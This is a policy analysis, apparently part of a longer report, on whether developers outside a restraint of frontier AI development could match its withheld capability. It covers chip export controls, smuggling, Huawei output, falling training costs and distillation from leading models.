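American controls on chip sales to China have changed often. The United States restricted all advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it required a license even for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. It dropped that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports itself. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, describes as the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's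 Bureau of Industry and Security put the change into force with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review.

The agency tightened the rules again with a regulation that took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the regulation concerns data centers anywhere in the world that rent computing to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. Anyone who exports advanced chips knowing that they will go to such a data center needs a license if the rented computing exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Operators who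 were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

The same regulation requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China, but it exempts most American-owned buyers. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. Cost therefore remains the only limit on how many chips developers in countries such as France or Japan can buy, unless a Chinese company owns the developer.

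The agency is taking public comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, and may revise it, so advocates of restraint could not count on it staying as it is. The rule is also hard to enforce against a buyer who hides behind a middleman, because it depends on what an exporter knows about its customers.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's total and 3% of the world's, roughly what xAI had at the time. Two earlier estimates, from the newsletter ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, are lower but well within the same range.

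| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute. Later evidence points toward the upper half of that range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that reached China. That is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the ratio of power to computing that Epoch AI calculated for OpenAI's data centers, although the count may include chips that arrived in 2026. Juniewicz also found, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to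 China via Malaysia*, that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

Smuggling weakens export controls as a barrier by letting Chinese developers get restricted chips, but at a higher price. Epoch AI notes that resellers in China may charge 1.5 to 2 times the official price, which adds billions to the cost of a large cluster. Selling the chips is legal inside China, which helps the trade survive when American prosecutors shut down a supplier.

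Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post written before the November rule, pointed out that American law did not cap rentals of even the most advanced chips and that cloud companies did not publish the amount. Renting could give Chinese companies more compute than smuggling, since it was generally legal and doesn't require moving hardware. The new licensing requirement could reduce renting, and the American government should at least learn something about its scale from the license applications.

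### What Huawei and SMIC make

Huawei is China's largest AI chip designer. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Because these chips are weaker than Nvidia's H100, they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or at most 6% given the uncertainty in the estimate.

Much of this output depends on foreign memory. About 430,000 of the chips use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled before American controls on it took effect or smuggled in afterward, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. About 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the other 750,000, half of the total, use slower memory that suits only some kinds of work. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028,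 around 1% of Nvidia's output.

SMIC makes the computing silicon for Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.07 million of these chips in 2026. Each contains two pieces of this silicon, about 400 square millimeters apiece, so SMIC would have to deliver more than 2 million working pieces. The previous model used pieces of about 665 square millimeters. Huawei probably made them smaller because a large piece is more likely to contain a defect, and SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's.

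Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad in September because Chinese customers want more than it can make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). For now, outsiders in other countries who cannot get American chips cannot simply turn to Huawei.

These figures are small beside Nvidia's, but under a restraint they are better compared with the computing power needed to reach a fixed target. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They put this at 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the most powerful site by their count. At the 25% utilization used in the previous section, each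 of the following quantities of chips could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in the time shown.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Rental threshold in the November rule | 760 | 84 years |
| Horinger | 81,000 | 9.5 months |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 35 days |
| Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 27 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 21 days |

The times for Huawei's chips are optimistic because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips spend more time idle. Even if Horinger's chips were only half as productive, though, the run would take about a year and a half. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has since planned a gigawatt-scale cluster of Huawei's newest chips,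 according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

China's disadvantage therefore limits how many such runs and preliminary experiments it can do, more than whether it can do a run at all. The disadvantage also shrinks in absolute terms if the target stays fixed. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it would approach the 20 million that chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

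### Training across scattered chips

No single Chinese developer has all the smuggled chips. One vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Prosecutors and journalists have described larger diversions, including one of about 141,000 H100-equivalents from the server maker Supermicro, but middlemen resold those too. An outsider whose chips are in many places has to make them work together.

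Training one model on chips at separate sites is difficult because the chips must keep exchanging the results of their calculations. Inside a data center, they do this over very fast connections. A company can also do it between its own sites, as Google did in 2023 when it used its private network to train Gemini Ultra across more than one of its data centers.

Groups without such a network have trained much smaller models. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained over the ordinary internet. In early 2026, its builders described the run as the largest of its kind. Each site trained by itself for a while, then sent the others a compressed summary of its changes. By the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, training on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

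Private individuals who pool their chips are therefore unlikely to reach the withheld capability soon. A large company or a state that owns several sites could lay fast connections between them, as Google did. American regulators seem to have expected tenants to link sites too, since the November rule counts linked data centers together. To assemble 100,000 H100s without a license, Chinese customers would have to rent just under the threshold at each of more than 130 separate data centers, then train across them without any operator learning that they were linked.

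### Who gets the chips that participants stop using

One objection to premise 3 is that a restraint could itself weaken the barrier, because chips that participants no longer need for training could go to outside developers at a lower price.

Suppose that the five leading developers use 40% of 16 million running H100-equivalents, and that they spend 60% of that compute on development, as Anthropic did in 2025. A complete halt to development would then free about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, and a tenth of that would give one outsider almost four times as much compute as the 100,000-chip cluster. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds all the AI compute that designers had sold by the end of 2025, so canceled orders for new chips could soon release more chips than idle clusters would.

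The participants would probably keep much of this capacity. They could use chips freed from training to serve their existing models to customers, and they would need compute for safety work. A slowdown would also free fewer chips than a halt. Long contracts oblige participants to keep paying for capacity whether or not they use it, but this also gives them a reason to sublet unused chips. Developers do rent chips to rivals, as SpaceX does to Anthropic.

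Lower chip rents alone would change little. If rents fell by a third, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $0.8 billion instead of $1.3 billion. This would help a startup that could raise only the smaller sum, but a developer that can spend $0.8 billion on one run can often find $1.3 billion. Rents might also rise again, because TSMC and the memory makers would build less capacity if their largest customers stopped ordering.

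Weaker export controls are a greater danger than cheaper chips. A chip company that has lost its biggest customers has a strong reason to lobby for permission to sell to others, and existing policy may make that permission easier to get. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, a license to sell H200s to China requires evidence that the sale will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. That is hard to show while American companies are buying every chip they can get. If they stopped, sellers could easily meet the condition, and the outsiders that the restraint most needs to delay could buy chips legally. To prevent this, governments backing a restraint would have to replace the condition with a limit that does not depend on American demand, and apply it to cloud companies as well as chip makers.

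## The falling cost of a fixed level of capability

The fourth premise fails if an outsider with few chips can wait until the withheld capability requires fewer chips. The length of the wait depends on how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls, which it can do even while the cost of developing frontier models rises.

According to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, the cost of training a program to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The cost has also fallen for language models. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023. Much smaller models have since passed it, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which scored 137 in August 2025. The best score reached 162 in June 2026.

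### Cheaper hardware and better methods

Pilz and colleagues attribute the falling cost to improvements in hardware price performance, which is the number of operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency, which is the performance a developer gets from a given number of operations. If each year a fixed capability needs a third as much compute as the year before, and compute gets 1.3 times cheaper, its cost falls by a factor of 3.9 (3 × 1.3) a year.

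Hardware progress is the easier part to measure, since researchers can divide a chip's speed by its price. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in this ratio at about 1.3 times a year. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling every two years, or about 1.4 times a year. Buyers do not always benefit. Rental prices rose in early 2026 because demand outran supply, and an outsider who cannot get new chips does not benefit at all.

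Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, because researchers have to hold capability fixed while comparing models that differ in size, data and age. Much of the later work starts from an estimate based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the estimate is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 each year.

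Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the measurement to newer models. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, then assumed that

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of one generation share the same methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. A year's progress therefore lets a developer cut ln(compute) by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, without losing capability, which means about 6 times less compute.

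The range around that figure runs from 1 to 50 times, mostly because k is uncertain. Two of the Llama generations give 4 and 5 times a year, and the third gives 20, which Ho and colleagues are suspicious of. When they estimated k from all models instead, a method that tends to understate progress, they got 2.7 times for the same frontier models. They also counted only the compute in the final training run. A developer that uses more compute to generate synthetic data beforehand can shrink the final run without shrinking the total, and this would look like an efficiency gain.

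In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved, instead of comparing published models. Most saved little, and together they saved less than a factor of ten. The large gains came from two changes that save more compute the bigger the training run is. One was replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use, and the other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data. Extrapolating from their small runs to the scale of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year.

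Gundlach and colleagues concluded that developers with little compute have gained much less from better algorithms than the leaders have. That would slow the poorest outsiders, but probably not the ones that matter most to a restraint. At the middle rental price and utilization used earlier for Grok 4, $50 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is over a thousand times the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so an outsider with that budget would also get the large gains from better algorithms.

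Two other estimates are close to a factor of 3 a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, got a factor of 3.5 by relating training compute to the length of the tasks that models can complete. *The Price of Progress* (2025) covers the cost of running models rather than training them. After removing hardware gains, it finds that the price of a fixed level of performance from open-weight models falls by a factor of about 3 a year.

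| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments on methods from 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times | not given |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open-weight models | about 3 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training, by length of task | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 |
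| Ho and colleagues | Training, by benchmark scores | 6 times | 1 to 50 |

Tadepalli's average is lower than most of the estimates it combines because it includes only the scale-independent part of Gundlach and colleagues' result, which is almost zero. Using their full figure of 2.1 times a year raises the average to 2.8. Some published figures are far higher, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year. A factor of 3 is a reasonable central value for a well-funded outsider. Multiplied by hardware gains of 1.3 times a year, it makes the total cost of a fixed capability fall by a factor of about 4 each year.

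### The thousandfold projection

In March 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, projected that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall by a factor of about 1,000 within five years, or about fourfold a year. CNAS combined hardware gains with a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every eight to nine months, and it assumed that new methods would stay widely available.

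The five years end in 2029, so for now the projection can only be checked against the rates measured since it was made. If hardware improves 1.3 times a year, the central estimates in the table imply that cost would fall by a factor of between 150 and almost 30,000 over five years. Algorithmic gains of 3 times a year imply a factor of about 900. The projection still looks reasonable, although the evidence would also fit a much smaller or larger number.

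Two models from this period allow a rougher check in dollars. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run cost about $80 million at rental prices. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months later and scored 133 on Epoch AI's index, against GPT-4's 126. DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million on its final run. The cost of matching GPT-4 therefore fell by a factor of at least 13 in 21 months, or a little over 4 per year. This is only one pair of models, and some of DeepSeek's saving may have come from studying the leading developers' work rather than from better algorithms.

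CNAS also estimated that by 2027, developers limited to older chips by export controls would pay about ten times as much for training. Even so, it thought they could match the leaders' models after a delay of only two to three years, because better algorithms would still lower their costs.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs have both what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect, in which more developers can afford any given capability, and a performance effect, in which each developer gets more capability from the same budget. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already drawn this distinction for improvements that let models learn from less data.

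To show how the two effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some new capability. As costs fall, the large investor becomes able to train one first, then the company, and finally the individual. But by the time the company can do so, the large investor has used the same fall in costs to train a much more capable model. The leaders' advantage lasts as long as they keep using the savings to train stronger models. In practice they also raise their spending, which widens the gap.

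Under a restraint, participants give up the performance effect, the greater capability they could reach as training becomes more efficient. Outsiders keep the access effect, the falling cost of reaching a given capability. The table below assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion today and that, in a race, this cost grows by a factor of 2.4 each year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues measured through 2023. It also assumes that the cost of matching today's best model falls by a factor of 4 each year, with or without a restraint.

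| Years from now | Largest run if the race continues | Cost of matching today's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $2.4 billion | $250 million |
| 2 | $5.8 billion | $63 million |
| 3 | $13.8 billion | $16 million |

An outsider with $50 million would have four fifths of what it needed to match the leaders if they had paused completely for two years, but less than a hundredth of what they were spending on a single run if they had raced instead.

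Pilz and colleagues describe a similar effect in applications with performance ceilings, such as reading handwritten digits. Once more compute hardly helps the leaders, smaller developers catch up. A restraint also limits the participants' performance, but outsiders can exceed that limit.

The performance effect also matters for defense. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to find security flaws before others exploit them with weaker ones. Participants that stopped improving their models would gradually lose this advantage, though they could still run many more copies of their existing models.

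### How long an outsider has to wait

These rates give a simple estimate of how long a lack of money keeps an outsider out. Let C be the cost today of reaching the capability, B the most that the outsider can spend, and g the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C/gᵗ. The outsider can afford it once C/gᵗ has fallen to B, which happens when gᵗ = C/B. Taking logarithms gives

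t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

Suppose C is $1 billion, roughly the cost of renting the compute for the largest known training run, and B is $50 million. The cost then has to fall by a factor of 20, which takes about 2.2 years at g = 4 and 2.7 years at g = 3.

Those two values of g roughly describe an outsider who can buy each new generation of chips and one who benefits only from better algorithms. Denying an outsider better hardware therefore adds only about six months to this wait. Export controls have a larger effect by limiting how many chips an outsider can get.

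The outsider may also have to pay for the experiments that lead up to the final run. OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its development compute in 2024, so a full development bill would be about $10 billion. That cost would have to fall by a factor of 200, which would take 3.8 years at g = 4 and 4.8 years at g = 3 if experiments get cheaper as fast as final runs do. The share of the larger bill that an outsider can avoid depends mainly on how much it can learn from the leaders.

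The next table gives the wait in years for other combinations. A ratio of 2 could mean that an outsider has $500 million and the run costs $1 billion.

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Cost is 2 times the budget | Cost is 20 times the budget | Cost is 200 times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the budget, even large differences in wealth have little effect on when outsiders can enter. At g = 4, an outsider with twice the budget can enter only six months earlier. The number of possible entrants could therefore grow quickly in the third and fourth years of a restraint.

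An outsider with a growing budget catches up even sooner. If it can double its spending every year, g in the formula becomes 2g, and the wait for the $50 million outsider falls from 2.2 years to 1.4. Investors might well provide the money, since they have less to fear from the leaders during a pause.

Other factors lengthen the wait. Nobody has built the model that participants withhold, so C is a forecast. If that model would cost 2.4 times as much as today's largest run, the outsider waits another 0.6 years at g = 4. Training also takes time. With $50 million, an outsider could rent 10,000 H100s for about three months, if a provider were willing to rent to it.

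### Whether progress would slow too

The formula assumes that g stays the same, but a restraint could lower it. The participants do much of the world's research on algorithms, and that research uses compute. If they did less of it, the cost of the withheld capability would fall more slowly and outsiders would have to wait longer.

Whitfill and colleagues have a model of this. Write A for algorithmic efficiency and E for the compute spent on experiments. They assume that

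dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

where β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments add. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growth at λ/β times that rate. If the growth of experiment compute halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves too.

The model also covers the case in which experiment compute stops growing. Suppose it has been growing 4.5-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli cites for training compute, while algorithmic efficiency has grown 3-fold a year. This makes λ/β about 0.73. If λ is 1 and experiment compute then stops growing, efficiency improves 2.8-fold over the next two years instead of 9-fold. The $50 million outsider, still getting hardware gains of 1.3-fold a year, would wait about 5.3 years instead of 2.2. If λ is 0.5, the wait is about 3.9 years.

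No restraint is likely to do this well, since the calculation freezes everybody's experiments, including those of outsiders. It also depends on the assumption that compute, rather than researchers, limits progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives evidence against this. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind two strong open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute their inventors used. A cap of eight H100 chips would still have allowed about half of them. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and renting the compute for them would cost around $100 today.

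Those figures are lower than the full cost of research because Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts, most of the later large-scale tests, and everything closed companies kept secret. The compute behind new innovations was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, a typical innovation will need about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would cost roughly $2.5 million at the same rental price. A state or a large company outside the restraint could pay for many such experiments.

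Gundlach and colleagues' results help explain how an algorithm can be invented with little compute even though algorithmic progress takes a lot of it. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM in their smallest comparison, and by their extrapolation about 350 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. A researcher with eight chips could have invented it without discovering how good it was. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress, because nobody would run the large tests that reveal which ideas work. A pause in large training runs might have this effect on methods for still larger models, but it should matter less to an outsider trying to match a capability at a scale the leaders have already reached.

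*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) also estimates directly whether researchers can make up for missing compute, using data on spending and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one version of the model, researchers could easily replace compute, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Another version assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the leading models. There the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers achieved nothing without extra compute. The study has only 27 observations and many of its inputs are estimates, so it cannot establish which version is right.

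The answer matters more as AI systems take over research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, experiment compute and data among the bottlenecks that could limit automated research. If labor is the main bottleneck, AI systems could remove it, and g could rise during a restraint even for outsiders with few chips for experiments.

Participants can influence g through what they agree to stop. A restraint that covers only the training of more capable models leaves them free to make existing ones cheaper to train and run, and they would have good commercial reasons to assign their idle researchers to this work. Tadepalli argues that governments wanting to slow the frontier should consider limiting efficiency gains before capability gains. Such a limit would be hard to enforce if, as Barnett found, half of all innovations need only a few chips. Keeping new methods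 secret may be easier. Pilz and colleagues note that the leading companies have published less and less about their methods, which now spread mainly when staff change jobs, when details leak or when others make the same discovery. CNAS's thousandfold fall in cost depends on outsiders getting new methods, so participants could make outsiders wait longer by keeping theirs secret, even if their own research continued.

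If algorithms keep improving at about their recent rate, a restraint that relies on a fixed limit on training compute will weaken every year. *The Closing Window* points out that governments would have to keep lowering the limit, until dangerous models could be trained on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after two years and about 4 × 10²³ after five. A training run of that last size costs $1 million at today's rental prices.

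## Learning from the leaders' models and research

The waiting times above reflect only methods that spread to everyone. Outsiders can also learn directly from the leading developers by studying their models, copying their research and hiring their staff. If this saves enough compute, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' chips could keep up with them, and the fourth premise would be false.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up with them. A tenfold gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The developer with less compute can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. For each option, Epoch AI examines whether that developer gains more than the one with more compute, because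 equal gains would leave the gap at tenfold.

In a race, what matters is how far developers are ahead of or behind each other. Under a restraint, a better method brings an outsider closer to the withheld capability even if the developers taking part in the restraint have the method too. But an outsider can copy the leaders only if they have already made something to copy.

### Inventing better methods

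A shortage of chips encourages developers to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek invented a cheaper method of reinforcement learning and a form of attention (the mechanism that lets a language model relate words to one another) that needs much less memory. Epoch AI adds that a developer with small training runs can more easily risk one on an unproven idea than a developer whose failed run would be very expensive.

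Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, released an open-weight model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that two design changes make K3 scale about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. One change lets each layer of the network draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a model with this change needed 20% less training compute to match a standard one, a gain of 1.25 times. K2 came out in July 2025, so even the full 2.5 times is a year's progress, slightly below the threefold yearly gain that the previous section took as typical. Moonshot seems only to have kept pace with the field.

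The leaders have their own advantages, since they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed the transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, and the first reasoning model. Epoch AI therefore thinks invention probably favors developers with more compute.

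### Reproducing the leaders' methods

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier program. Academic researchers knew the outline of its design but not the details, and within seven months they had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's total. The team used 64 chips for four weeks.

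Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread even faster. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and several developers had their own within months. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. Learning that a method works can help other developers nearly as much as learning the details, because they then know where to concentrate their effort.

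Epoch AI still doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold gap. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would move further ahead in that time. The leaders can also copy their followers, especially those that publish their work. MiniMax and Z.ai spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs.

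Restraint removes the first two of these objections, since the leaders are no longer moving ahead. It also means nobody would announce another breakthrough like o1, so outsiders would have to find out for themselves which ideas work.

### Training on the leaders' outputs

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation as training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use the word more loosely, for any training on a stronger model's outputs. This looser kind of distillation requires only the access to the teacher that a paying customer has.

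It also takes little data. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in all. A token is a word or part of one. The smaller models were versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already trained, so the method only added reasoning to existing models. The scores below are percentages on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

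| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student model keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but little more than a third of it on AIME, a harder test. Estimates of the compute that distillation saves also vary by test. To reach a given score, a distilled model needed several times less pre-training compute than an ordinary one on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Epoch AI considers the MATH result too dependent on one test to generalize.

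Broader tests suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Since the other techniques also helped, distillation cut the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's small models also hint at savings. GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. However, small distilled models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge, and developers may tune them to do well on particular benchmarks.

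In what it calls a weak guess, Epoch AI estimates that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. It doubts that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Reasoning across many kinds of task also usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, and a follower has to pay for that compute.

The data for distillation is cheap. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax. If each exchange had about 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI uses, MiniMax collected 130 billion tokens, over thirty times as many as DeepSeek used to train the student models in the table. At the price Liu (2026) gives for Claude Sonnet 5 in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, $10 per million output tokens, this data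 would cost about $1.3 million, less than 1% of MiniMax's yearly spending on development compute.

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million bought

DeepSeek's figure comes from its technical report on V3, the model it released in December 2024. The company counted about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 and assumed a rent of $2 an hour. It had 2,048 of these chips, enough to finish the run in under two months. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the purchase of the cluster. Buying the cluster would cost about $100 million if costs scale down from the $5 billion estimated earlier for 100,000 chips.

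A month later DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which came close to o1 on some benchmarks and caused turmoil in the stock market. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the training of V3. It speculatively estimates about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, assuming OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added little compute. At the middle rental price and utilization used earlier for Grok 4, the two runs would cost about $10 million and $100 million. If the o1 estimate is right, DeepSeek nearly matched a leading model with about a tenth of the training compute.

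NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's training run misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. The advisory lists twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. Most of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after the original versions of V3 and R1, so they could have helped only with later updates. The list also includes OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available before the $5.6 million run.

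Adding the price of the data would hardly change the figure, since even 4 billion tokens at $10 per million would cost only $40,000. The figure also omits the much larger amount that OpenAI and others spent developing the teacher models, but an entrant doesn't pay that. DeepSeek's own spending is therefore the right measure of how hard it is to enter, as long as a teacher model exists and the spending includes its earlier research and chips.

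The timing also helped DeepSeek. Reasoning was a new method that gave everyone who adopted it a large jump in performance, so a quick follower could nearly catch the leader before the leader had scaled it up. Epoch AI considers such breakthroughs the main exception to its conclusion that compute decides who reaches the frontier. DeepSeek showed that a skilled company with a few thousand chips can match a capability soon after somebody else demonstrates it, but not that such a company could have developed it first.

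### How much followers depend on their teachers

Anthropic's counts of the exchanges it attributes to Chinese developers rose sharply during 2026. The later figures come from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Developer | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
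| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | none | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |

Some of the rise may come from better detection, and the totals cover different periods. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had earlier told American lawmakers that Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. The totals also include work other than distillation in the narrow sense, such as having Claude grade other models' answers.

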